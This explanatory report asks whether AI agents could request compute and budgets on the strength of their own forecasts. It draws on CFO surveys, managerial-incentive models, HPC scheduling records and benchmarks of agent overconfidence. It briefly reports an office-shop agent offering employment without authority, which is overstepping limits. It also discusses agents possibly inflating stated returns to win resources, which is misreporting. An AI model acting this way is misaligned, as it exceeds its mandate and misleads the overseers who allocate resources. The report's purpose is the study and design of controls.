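# Letting AI agents justify their own compute and resource requests

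## What happens when an AI agent asks for resources

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. It might write code, run it, read the result and choose what to do next, sometimes for days without a person stepping in. An organisation that runs many agents has to decide how much computing power, money and staff time each one may use. It can give every agent a fixed allowance. It can also let each agent state what it plans to do, what resources it needs and how the organisation should benefit, and then approve the requests with the greatest expected benefit.

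Large firms have long handled managers' requests the second way. A divisional manager who wants a new production line sends head office a forecast of its profits, and head office weighs that forecast against those of other divisions. The well-known weakness is that the person who knows the project best also wants the money, and finance chiefs report that their managers overstate returns to get it. An AI agent may or may not do the same, and the controls firms built for managers may or may not work on it.

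The requester is the manager or agent that asks for resources and supplies the estimate. The approver is the person, fixed rule or other AI model that decides on the request. The stated return is the gain per unit of resource that the requester predicts for its own project.

### What an agent can ask for

The most familiar resource is tokens, the fragments of text (about three-quarters of a word each) by which AI companies bill their customers. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece written with Joe Mohen, put the price at $2 to $8 per million. An agent may want more tokens to reason for longer or to retry a failed step. *BAGEN* (2026) tested agents on something close to one part of such a request, estimating how many tokens they need. Partway through a task, the prompt gives the agent the number of tokens used in each turn and the overall limit. The agent must then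 estimate whether it can finish within the limit and, if so, give a range for the tokens it still needs.

Tokens are a small part of the cost of running an agent that does machine-learning research. Its experiments run on GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) puts the rent for each GPU at about seven dollars an hour. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was given four simulated GPUs and asked which of nine optimizers (procedures for adjusting a model during training) to adopt. It is clear within half an hour that eight of the nine cannot pass the test, so a careful engineer would stop those eight and have the answer in 4.0 hours. The agent trained all nine to the end, which took 19.0 hours. It reached the right answer, using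 about $2 of tokens and about $520 of GPU time.

Agents also spend money directly. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that Link, a tool from the payment company Stripe, powers about 200 agents, some of which make purchases for their users.

Human time is the resource organisations most easily forget to count. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop. When an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying, it tried to recruit that employee as a security officer with an opening offer of $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Staff also stocked the shelves and sorted out problems with customers, and the hours they spent would not appear on a token bill.

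### The request and its stated return

Suppose an organisation gives its agents an internal currency, credits, which they can spend on any of these things. An agent asks for 1,000 credits for a project that will be worth 2,000 credits if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It states a 75% chance of success. The expected value is then 0.75 × 2,000 = 1,500 credits, which is 500 more than the cost, so the agent claims a return of 50%. In general, with a chance of success *p*, a value if successful *V* and a cost *C*:

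stated return = (*pV* − *C*) / *C*

In the example, *V* is twice *C*, so the formula becomes 2*p* − 1, and each percentage point added to the chance of success adds two points to the expected return. If the real chance is 60%, the expected return is 20%. At 50% the project only breaks even, and at 40% the organisation should expect to lose a fifth of what it put in. The case for funding therefore depends entirely on *p*, and the approver cannot tell whether the estimate of *p* is right. Even the project's result can't establish this, because a project with a true 75% chance of success still fails one time in four.

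Private information is what the requester knows about the project and the approver does not. The agent may have read the code, run some small trials and seen which of them failed. An approver could in principle read the complete log of this work, whereas head office can never read a manager's thoughts. But reading the log carefully takes time that the approver was hoping to save. The chance of success and the cost are often harder for the approver to judge than the value *V*, because the organisation may know better than the agent what a finished piece of work is worth to it.

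The optimizer run shows that busy GPUs can hide waste. The GPUs were in use 93% of the time, so an approver checking this usual measure would have thought the project well run. Yet the question required only 15.4 of the 70.6 GPU-hours of training that the agent could launch. If the agent had asked in advance for enough time to run everything, more than three-quarters of the grant would have been slack, meaning resources beyond what the project needs. Across eight models working without help, Pakhomov and colleagues found that 52% of GPU time went to work the answer needed and 22% to work it did not, while the GPUs sat idle for the rest. These shares probably overstate the problem for research in general, because the team kept only tasks on which the waste persisted. Still, the study shows that an agent can reach the right answer using nearly five times the necessary GPU time without any obvious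 sign of a problem. The agents had their GPUs from the start and never had to justify them, so their waste was not an attempt to gain anything.

### Honest error and inflation

A stated return can be wrong because the agent made an honest error or because it inflated its request. The form looks the same in both cases, and the organisation loses the same amount. Suppose the real chance of success in the standing example is 55%, which makes the true return 10%, but the agent writes 75%. This is an honest error if 75% is the agent's best estimate, but inflation if its best estimate is 55% and it writes 75% because a lower figure would not win the credits.

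Honest error and deliberate inflation need different remedies. Honest error tends to follow a pattern, so an approver who learns from past projects that an agent's estimates run 20 points high can subtract 20 points. An agent that inflates its estimates can adapt to this correction by writing 95% instead of 75%. A single request can also combine the two, as when an agent believes a project has a 65% chance of success and states 75%, but the real chance is 55%.

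A workable definition of what an AI agent "believes" is the estimate it gives when nothing depends on the answer. If its estimate is higher when the answer decides its budget, the difference is inflation. An organisation can check this by giving two copies of the agent the same files and putting a budget at stake for only one, which it can't do with a manager. The comparison misses an agent that has learned in training to overstate its chances whether or not a budget is at stake.

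### Who decides, and under what limits

When the approver is a rule, decisions are fast and take little compute. *PORA* (2026) gives a small example. Before each step of a task, a controller uses the history so far and the remaining budget and rounds to propose a short or long reasoning allowance for the agent. Fixed rules then turn the proposal into a grant, which may differ from it. Such rules can keep the agent within its budget, but a rule that takes the agent's 75% as an input cannot detect that the number should have been 55%.

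A person can ask questions, but this takes up their time. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent no payment interface so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. Checking every purchase is manageable for a shop the size of an office fridge, but it would be a lot of work in a company whose agents file requests all day.

In the same experiment, Anthropic also tried a model as approver, putting an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash above Claudius with standing rules that required the CEO's approval for all financial decisions. Cash denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those forgo the revenue entirely. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and so having the same blind spots.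 That is plausible, but the company was changing prompts, tools and models over the same months, and nobody ran the shop with a different model as CEO for comparison. The safer conclusion is that adding an approver does not by itself add scrutiny.

Whoever decides, the organisation can apply three controls from corporate finance. A hurdle rate is the minimum stated return a project needs to be funded. With a 20% hurdle, the example passes on its stated return of 50% but would fail on its true return of 10%. Under hard rationing, the organisation fixes the total in advance and does not raise it however good the requests look, so even a request with a 50% return may go unfunded if others offer more. A post-audit later compares the results forecast for a funded project with its actual results.

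### How firms control agent spending in late 2026

Companies mostly use blunter tools, such as limits on what each employee can spend. Many of them urged staff in early 2026 to use as much AI as possible, then faced the bills. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, described one business where a single employee spent over $150,000 a month on tokens, and reported that Uber had capped each employee at $1,500 a month. From October, the consulting firm Accenture paid $29 a month per person toward Claude from a central budget and charged anything above that to a project, according to an internal announcement that Cohen described. Accenture denies having put a firm limit on its people's access. It has also written that in some of its environments, it gets hundreds of requests a day to lift individual spending limits. Those requests concern limits on staff,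 not agents, but their number gives some idea of how many an approver might face if agents could ask too.

Controls on the agents themselves are patchy. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported on a survey of 107 enterprises:

| Main way of controlling agent spending | Share of enterprises |
|---|---|
| Budget caps or throttling built into the vendor's platform | 30% |
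| Their own gateway, which intercepts runaway agents | 25% |
| Routing heavy work to cheaper models | about 25% |
| Reading logs afterwards, with no real-time stop | 21% |

Company size made little difference. Among enterprises with at least 10,000 employees, 18% had only after-the-fact control, compared with 23% of smaller ones. The sample is small, and the respondents described their own systems.

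*企業導入 AI Agent 陷成本泥淖 近半數預算失控超支* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reported that the software-review site G2 found unexpected cost overruns at 46% of companies with agents in production. Runaway agents account for only part of that figure, since the causes also included unbudgeted integration work and insufficient technical support after launch. The survey report advised buyers to insist on a spending limit for each agent, with an automatic cutoff when the agent reaches it.

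A cap of this kind protects against an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't take into account what the spending is for. It stops an agent that is one step short of finishing a valuable project as well as one that keeps repeating the same failed call. Cohen and Mohen make a similar complaint, arguing that firms should compare what a finished piece of work costs with AI and without it. One of their examples is a website that an agency had quoted at $60,000 and that three of their own staff produced for a few hundred dollars in tokens. Their examples are success stories picked by two executives with an interest in AI, and they leave out what the same firms spent on work that came to nothing. Still, the complaint holds in principle, because a limit that ignores returns will sometimes cut the wrong project. An organisation that wants to do better needs an estimate of the return.

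Some researchers think agents should not have to ask for resources. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents its own machine with eight GPUs and let them start any experiment they liked. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents trained a small raw language model to the level of its vendor's finished version. Earlier versions of the system had required a form for each training recipe and an approval for each experiment. The researchers dropped both because, in their experience, they held stronger agents back more than they helped. They published no comparison of the two set-ups, and their agents shared a single goal and did not have to compete with anyone else for GPUs. An organisation with fifty unrelated projects and one cluster still has to decide who gets what. Even then, a request process has to improve the allocation by more than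 it slows the work.

### Funding agents on their own forecasts

Research prototypes come closest to the full arrangement. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) splits a problem into sub-tasks and auctions each one among several AI models. Every model gives its confidence that it can do the sub-task.

 

Because models often claim high confidence in wrong answers, the system does not take that figure at face value. It first adjusts it for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the sub-tasks given 70%, about 70% should succeed. The sub-task then goes to the model with the highest score:

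score = *p*^γ − β × cost

Here *p* is the corrected confidence, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the differences between high confidences, cost runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much cost matters. For example, when γ is 1, a strong model might have a corrected confidence of 90% and a cost of 0.8, and a weak one 80% and 0.1. The strong model scores higher when β is 0.1 (0.82 to 0.79), but the weak one scores higher when β is 0.5 (0.75 to 0.50).

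On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the auction scored 71.9%, against 68.1% for the stronger model working alone. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it scored 93.3% against 89.5%, a gap of about one problem. Zhou and colleagues set β to 0.001 for these results, so the auction in effect chose on confidence and used cost only to break ties. The formula also has no term for the value of a sub-task, and no model in the auction asks for a budget. The prototype supports the narrower claim that corrected self-estimates can be good enough to decide which model does a piece of work.

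Other designs handle private information differently. In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform that runs the auction uses its own model to predict how agents will perform, so it depends less on what they report. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives each agent a small neural network that estimates what a step is worth and learns how far below that value to bid to keep a profit. These agents understate the value because a winning bidder pays. An agent that asks its organisation for credits pays nothing for a high estimate unless someone arranges for it to, so any incentive to misstate is an incentive to overstate.

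As of early December 2026, no organisation was publicly known to grant its agents resources according to the returns they predict for their own projects, though some firm may well be doing so without disclosing it. The arrangement is still largely hypothetical, and only humans have a long record of forecasting their own returns to win resources.

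## How managers and computer users overstate their case

The most detailed recent picture of how firms treat managers' forecasts comes from a survey of the chief financial officers (CFOs) who approve them. For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (2024), Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes sent a questionnaire in April 2010 to 992 Western European companies that operate in more than one industry, and 115 CFOs completed it.

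### What finance chiefs report

Nearly all the CFOs (98%) receive detailed financial forecasts with their divisions' investment proposals. Only about a third consider these forecasts relatively reliable, and 50.9% said the forecasts are higher than actual outcomes. Most CFOs are also poorly placed to correct them, since 71% agreed that divisional managers know more about their businesses than head office does.

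The survey also found that 56% of CFOs agreed that their divisional managers would rather run a large division with more capital than a small one with less, a preference that economists call empire-building. The same share said that managers try to influence head office's decisions about capital. Of the CFOs who saw empire-building, 68% also saw this lobbying, compared with 40% of the rest. Few CFOs think their managers are lazy; only 11% believed that managers would work harder if their divisions were independent companies.

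Despite this distrust, firms let managers spend a good deal without asking. Almost all (97%) require head office's approval for investments above a certain size. The median threshold is €500,000, and the mean is €5 million because a few firms set theirs far higher. On average, 39% of a year's capital spending needs no explicit sign-off. Firms seem to delegate less when they trust managers less, since that share was 32% in firms whose CFOs reported more serious conflicts of interest with divisional managers and 44% in the others.

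The head office of the median firm receives 20 proposals a year, and firms approve 78% of proposals on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that managers may hold back weak proposals to protect their reputations, so the high approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of lax review. An approver who gets 20 proposals a year also has time to study each of them, unlike one who gets hundreds of requests a day.

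The CFOs then rated nine practices by how important each was in their firm for getting truthful forecasts:

| Practice | CFOs rating it very or highly important |
|---|---|
| Tying divisional managers' pay to the whole firm's results | 73% |
| Requiring proposals that head office can verify | 69% |
| Setting the hurdle rate above the true cost of capital | 53% |
| Post-audits | 44% |
| Guaranteeing each division a minimum budget | 33% |
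| Giving more weight to outside information about the industry | 24% |
| Discounting distant profits more heavily than usual | 22% |
| Making more of a manager's pay depend on performance if the manager claims better prospects | 17% |
| Rotating managers between divisions | 13% |

Among firms with more serious conflicts of interest, 84% of CFOs rated the first practice highly, against 62% at other firms. Fewer of them rated raised hurdle rates highly (44% against 62%), though the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker. Post-audits mattered to 62% of firms with four or more lines of business but to only 29% of firms with two or three. Changing the mix of managers' pay, the practice that comes closest to making them bet on their own forecasts, is near the bottom of the list. These figures show what CFOs consider important, and a popular practice may still do little to make forecasts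 honest.

CFOs consider more than the stated return when they allocate capital. The most popular financial measure, the internal rate of return, was very or highly important to 70% of them. But 79% gave the same rating to their own assessment of the divisional manager's abilities, and 83% to strategic information that only head office has. So a forecast from a manager with a good record probably counts for more than the same forecast from someone else, which reduces the harm a single inflated forecast can do.

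The survey is limited because it measures perceptions, and its anonymity kept the researchers from comparing a CFO's answers with the firm's accounts. The response rate was 11.6%, higher than in most similar surveys but still low, and large firms and firms from German-speaking countries were more likely to respond. The answers are also more than 16 years old and came soon after a deep recession, which would have made many honest forecasts from 2007 look too high. The most important limitation is that the 50.9% includes honest error as well as inflation, because a CFO can't easily tell them apart.

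### Forecasts compared with results

Post-audit studies avoid the problem of perception by comparing forecasts with what happened. Soares, Coutinho and Martins (2007), in *Forecasting Errors in Capital Budgeting*, compared the two for companies that had applied to a Portuguese government agency for investment subsidies. Sales fell significantly short of the forecasts, which made the projects less profitable than the companies had predicted. Forecasts of operating costs were quite accurate, but errors in forecasts of the investment cost varied widely.

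Applicants who inflate the numbers that are hardest to check would produce this pattern. An official can compare a forecast of wages or electricity with current bills, but next year's sales depend on customers who have not yet bought anything. The same uncertainty also makes sales harder to forecast honestly, so the pattern doesn't prove that applicants inflate their forecasts deliberately. *Better forecasting for large capital projects*, published by the consultancy McKinsey, also attributes the usual shortfall to both honest mistakes and strategic manipulation, and finds that companies underestimate costs as well as overestimating benefits.

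Forecasts can also disappoint when nobody is biased. Suppose ten projects would each return 10%, but their managers' honest, imprecise estimates are 0% for five of them and 20% for the other five. A firm with a 15% hurdle funds the five projects with estimates of 20%. All five then return half of what their managers forecast, although the ten estimates were right on average. In a firm that approves 78% of proposals, head office's selection adds little to this effect, but managers have already chosen which ideas to propose, which has the same effect. Anyone who audits only funded projects will therefore find some overstatement even among honest requesters, whether they are managers or AI agents.

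### Why managers would inflate

Economists have several explanations for why managers push for more capital than their projects warrant. These explanations rest on different assumptions about what managers want, which affects whether each could apply to an AI agent.

Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, show how a weak division can end up with too much capital without a single false forecast. In their model, a manager divides working hours between running the division and building a stronger bargaining position, for example by speaking at industry events to attract other employers. An hour away from real work costs little in a weak division, because it would have produced little. Managers of weak divisions therefore spend more time on their bargaining position. When the chief executive later wants to keep such a manager, the offer has to satisfy this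 condition:

salary + private benefits of running the division ≥ value of the outside offer

A division manager's private benefits, such as status and perks, grow with the division's output. The chief executive can therefore keep the manager from leaving with either a higher salary or more capital for the division. Shareholders would prefer the higher salary, since it leaves capital where it earns the most. But the chief executive also has private interests and would rather give up capital than cash, so the weak division gets money that a stronger one could have used better. This explains the lobbying that CFOs complain about better than it explains inflated numbers. It also depends on a manager who can threaten to leave, and an AI agent has no outside offer to bargain with.

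Ozbas (2003), in *Integration, Organizational Processes and Allocation of Resources*, asks why managers exaggerate their forecasts when the results will later expose them. In the model, managers are either capable or weak, and they know which they are, but head office does not. A weak manager always has a bad project, while a capable manager sometimes has a good one. In each of two years, managers tell head office whether their project is good, and head office divides its capital among those who say so. After seeing the first year's results, head office gives the second year's capital to the managers it believes are capable.

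To illustrate the incentives, suppose a firm has €100 million to allocate each year and two managers compete for it. A good project returns €1.60 for each euro and a bad one €1.10, and a capable manager has an even chance of a good project each year. Managers value capital in proportion to the return they expect to earn on it, and they value next year's capital at 90% of this year's. A manager who calls a bad project good gets €50 million more this year. When the result reveals the exaggeration, head office concludes that the manager is weak and gives that manager €50 million less next year.

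A capable manager who exaggerates gains 50 × 1.10 = 55 but loses 50 × 1.35 × 0.9 = 60.75, because next year's project will return €1.35 on average. The capable manager therefore does better by being honest. A weak manager gains the same 55 but loses only 50 × 1.10 × 0.9 = 49.5, because next year's project will be bad as well. So the weak manager exaggerates, even knowing that the truth will come out.

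Adding a third manager can make exaggeration worthwhile for capable managers. Suppose all three are capable and all have bad projects. If they tell the truth, each gets a third of the capital in both years. If one exaggerates, that manager gets all of it this year, a gain of two-thirds, and loses only one-third next year. A manager does not know what projects the others have, so the decision depends on the odds. If nine in ten managers are capable, a capable manager who exaggerates about a bad project gains about €48 million this year on average and loses about €37 million next year. The manager values the gain at 53 and the loss at 45, so exaggerating is worthwhile. With these numbers, capable managers with bad projects exaggerate at least some of the time once more than about three-quarters of managers are capable. Ozbas quotes an executive from a 1970 study of capital budgeting who described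 the result: "We're making 5% on all those 35% projects."

When managers in this model are honest, it is because a reputation has value in the second year. In the final year they have no reputation left to protect, and they all claim to have a good project. An AI agent that requests resources and starts each task with no record of its past forecasts would always be in the same position as a manager in the final year. An organisation could change that by keeping a record of the agent's forecasts and basing its later funding on it.

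In both of these models, managers enjoy controlling capital. Inderst and Klein (2007), in *Innovation, endogenous overinvestment, and incentive pay*, show that a bias towards funding can arise without that assumption. Coming up with new projects takes effort, so a firm that wants its managers to do it has to pay them more when an idea goes ahead than when there is no project. That reward also gives a manager who has an idea a reason to recommend it even if it looks poor.

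Suppose a project costs €1 million and brings in €2 million if it succeeds, so the firm should fund it only if the chance of success is above 50%. The manager earns €100,000 if the firm funds nothing. If the firm pays €120,000 whenever it funds the manager's idea, the manager gains from every approval, however bad the idea. If it instead pays €50,000 plus a €100,000 bonus for success, the manager expects to gain only when the chance is above 50%, which matches the firm's own threshold. But people won't always accept such a low basic salary. With a basic salary of €80,000 and the same bonus, the manager will want funding for anything with more than a 20% chance. A smaller bonus would correct this but would give the manager less reason to look for ideas.

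This explanation carries over to AI agents more easily than the others because it doesn't depend on a desire for power or status. An agent rewarded in training for carrying out projects, but not for advising against bad ones, could learn to recommend weak projects for the same reason. Competition for a limited budget makes the bias worse in Inderst and Klein's model, as it does in Ozbas's.

### Honesty in the laboratory

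Experiments suggest that many people don't misreport every time they could gain from it, although the theories all assume they do. In the usual design, a participant plays a manager who knows what a project will cost, while head office does not. The manager requests a budget and keeps whatever the project doesn't use. If the true cost is 400 credits and head office will pay up to 600, a purely self-interested manager asks for 600 and keeps 200 as slack. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) found that many participants reported honestly even though they could have kept more by lying. In later experiments, too, people often padded their budgets by less than they could have.

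Simpler tests of lying give similar results. A participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't prove that any individual lied, but they can tell from the average report how much lying took place. In experiments like this with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, participants gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this hardly changed when the stakes rose 500-fold.

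Some of this restraint may come from a wish to look honest. *Honest Lies* describes an experiment in which participants predicted die rolls, reported the results themselves, and were paid for accurate predictions. Participants who planned to lie could have earned the most by predicting the results they planned to report. Most did not, because such predictions would have looked suspicious. About 95% of participants gave up some money to appear honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself, and once people had made themselves look honest, they cheated as much as they could. A manager who submits a high but believable forecast may be doing something similar.

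Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that participants reported less honestly when the slack benefited colleagues as well as themselves, apparently because sharing the benefit made the misreporting easier to justify. Real divisional managers are usually in that position, since extra capital also helps their staff, so experiments in which only the manager gains may make firms look more honest than they are. In the experiment described in *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, stronger incentive pay led participants to report less truthfully. Honest peers made participants more truthful, but less so when the incentives were strong. This suggests that a firm should check what its bonuses reward before relying on them for honest forecasts. It doesn't refute the CFOs' favourite remedy, pay tied to the whole firm's results, which is meant to make a false report costly to the person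 who files it.

These participants also had less at stake than a manager whose career depends on a project, and in the standard design they did not have to compete for a fixed sum. The findings still matter for any attempt to copy corporate controls. A control that works tolerably well on managers may do so partly because many people dislike lying. If an AI agent lacks that reluctance, the same control will have to prevent more lying.

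### Padding and faking on shared computers

People have also requested computing power for decades, and their requests on shared machines are the closest precedent for an agent's. Universities and laboratories run large computers on which many users submit jobs to a queue. Some of these systems require each user to estimate how long a job will run. While a large job waits for enough processors to become free, the scheduler uses the estimates to find short jobs that can jump ahead, run on the idle processors and finish in time. This is called backfilling.

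A low run-time estimate helps a job fit into a gap and start sooner, but the system kills any job that runs past its estimate. The designers expected these opposing pressures to produce accurate estimates. *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* (Mu'alem and Feitelson, 2001) checked this against records of about 175,000 jobs on three machines, at Cornell, in San Diego and at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology.

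Users' estimates of how long their jobs would run were poor. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and finished normally, the share of requested time used was spread fairly evenly from almost none to all of it. Between 4% and 13% of jobs on each machine used 100% of their time, but nearly all of those ended there because the system killed them at their limit, not because users had estimated accurately. Mu'alem and Feitelson conclude that users cared much more about keeping their jobs from being killed than about helping the scheduler.

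The users padded their estimates less out of greed than to avoid losing hours of work, even though padding meant a longer wait. An AI agent under a hard token limit could have a similar reason to ask for too much. An organisation that sees padded requests should therefore check what happens to an agent that runs out. Letting the agent apply for an extension might reduce padding more than a stricter review would.

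The padding also did less harm than one might expect. When Mu'alem and Feitelson doubled every user's estimate in simulations, the average time from submitting a job to its completion fell on all three machines, by 1% to 11% depending on the machine and the scheduling method. Loose estimates seem to give the scheduler more flexibility in fitting jobs together. But on two of the three machines, exact run times would have given faster service than the users' own estimates did. Later researchers have disagreed about how much accuracy helps, and some found that accurate estimates are clearly better if the scheduler puts short jobs first.

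Padded requests do little harm on a cluster because a job that finishes early releases its processors at once. A manager who receives €5 million for a €4 million project doesn't automatically return the extra money and can usually find a use for it. This is a reason to make agents' grants return unused credits automatically, at least for resources such as GPU time that another project can use immediately.

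An alternative is to ignore the user's estimate and predict a job's running time from past jobs. Mu'alem and Feitelson tested this on the Cornell records, using the average of a user's earlier runs of the same program on the same number of processors, plus a safety margin of one and a half standard deviations. The predictions were closer to the truth than the users' estimates, but they were too low for 19% of the jobs, which the scheduler would have killed. About half of those jobs had no recent history, so the system had used a general figure instead. A wider margin would have saved more jobs but lost much of the accuracy. An approver can use a track record to correct a requester's estimate, but one who relies on it alone will cut off some good work.

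Other users have bent the rules to get more than their share. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), which proposed a new way of sharing clusters, gives two examples from industry. One company set separate quotas for map and reduce, the two stages of a common type of data-processing job. Some users noticed that the map quota was low, so they disguised map work as reduce work. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Users responded by running loops that did nothing except occupy the processor.

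These anecdotes don't show how common such tricks are, but unlike the run-time records, they do show people misrepresenting their needs to get computing power. The search company's rule would suit AI agents poorly, even honest ones, because the agent that trained all nine optimizers would have qualified for a dedicated machine despite its waste.

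## How wrong AI agents are about their own success and costs

When nothing depends on an AI agent's estimate of its own success or costs, we can treat its errors as honest mistakes. These mistakes are large, and not all of them would strengthen a request for resources.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changes to several files. One copy of a model did each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success before the work (when they could read the code but not run it), at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished solution. In a separate test, the researchers told the model to look for bugs in the solution before giving its estimate.

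| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimate an agent makes before starting work is the closest to a funding request. If each successful task were worth twice the cost of attempting it, as in the running example, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimated success rate of 70% would imply a 40% return. At its actual success rate of 35%, the organisation would lose 30% of the money it spent. Gemini 3 Pro's estimate would imply a 98% return, but the organisation would lose 56%.

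*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models in a simulated business where they could accept or decline programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a model should have accepted only those it had a better than even chance of completing. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, and none fully corrected this after seeing its own failures. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor results came from the estimates. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did earn more with experience, but mainly because they declined more contracts, not because they chose much better ones. Overconfidence lost these models simulated money, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to gain something.

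### Telling good projects from bad ones

An agent that is overconfident on average has poor calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to projects that will succeed than to projects that will fail. Suppose an agent states 90% for projects with a true chance of 60%, and 70% for projects with a true chance of 40%. Its estimates are 30 points too high, but they put the projects in the right order, and an approver who knows about the error can subtract it. An agent that states 50% for every project, when half of them succeed, is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing between projects, and no correction can fix that. Discrimination matters more than calibration for an organisation that ranks requests.

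Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made before starting work scored 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A score of 0.62 is only slightly useful. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, funding only the higher-rated half of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks would raise its success rate from 35% to about 43%, compared with 70% if the estimates separated successes from failures perfectly. The sample was small, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

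Seeing the finished solution did not improve the three models' estimates. All three scored slightly lower on estimates made after the work than on those made before it, although the differences could be due to chance. On one task, a model's estimate beforehand was a 45% chance of success, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible-looking solution, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

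As Claude Opus 4.5 worked, its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks that went on to succeed than on those that failed, so an approver who withdrew funding whenever the agent lost confidence would have stopped both kinds.

Asking the models to hunt for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points, which improved calibration. It also seemed to improve discrimination for Claude (from 0.55 to 0.64) and Gemini (from 0.51 to 0.57), though the sample was too small to be sure. In one case, a one-line fix got an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review but 25% in the bug hunt, which revealed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell equally for good and bad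 solutions, so rescaling its original estimates would have worked better. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. Kaddour and colleagues tried it only on finished work, so their results don't show whether it would help an approver to ask why a proposed project might fail.

Calibration matters again when different agents compete for the same resources. If requests were ranked by estimated chance of success, Gemini 3 Pro's 99% would beat GPT-5.2-Codex's 70%, even though GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded more often. Unless the approver corrects each agent's estimates separately, the resources go to the most overconfident agent.

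### Newer and trained models

Those models are now about a year old. Newer ones complete far more tasks but don't seem much better at judging their work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished pieces of code were correct. The models were right 53% of the time.

In the same study, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. A request failed about twice as often when the existing code was broken, and the agents rarely found the earlier mistake. An agent that asks for money to continue its own project may therefore give an estimate that is reasonable only if its earlier work is correct.

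Agents are also overconfident outside programming. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a robot or a simulated body. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. They lowered this prediction as they worked, but their estimates of how much they had already done were still 11 to 22 points too high.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks that required them to find and operate specialist models. Telling an agent which specialist model to use, and how, improved its calibration and reduced its costs. But chance also played a large part. In 42% of the set-ups, the agent finished some runs but not others when the researchers repeated them unchanged. Even an agent with perfect self-knowledge could not have predicted the result of a single run in those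 set-ups.

Training can improve discrimination, at least in a small model. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this score reflects how far each run had progressed, which doesn't help an approver judge a project that hasn't started. In live tests, the gain in the first few steps was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10. Most of that gain came from recognising which tasks were too hard. The model remained poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but this matters less to an approver, who has to choose between tasks.

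### Tokens and time

A stated return also depends on the cost, and agents usually underestimate how many tokens they will need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect each of 500 programming tasks and then predict how many tokens they would use. All eight underestimated, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly.

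Underestimating a project's cost inflates its return, just as overestimating its chance of success does. In the running example, the stated return of 50% falls to zero if the project costs 1,500 credits instead of 1,000.

Agents can easily underestimate how many tokens they will use because the model normally rereads the whole history of the task at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to that history, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten steps, but 210,000 over twenty. An agent that expects half as many steps as it needs will therefore predict only about a quarter of the tokens. This probably explains some of the error, since Bai and colleagues found the largest underestimates for the tokens that models read rather than write.

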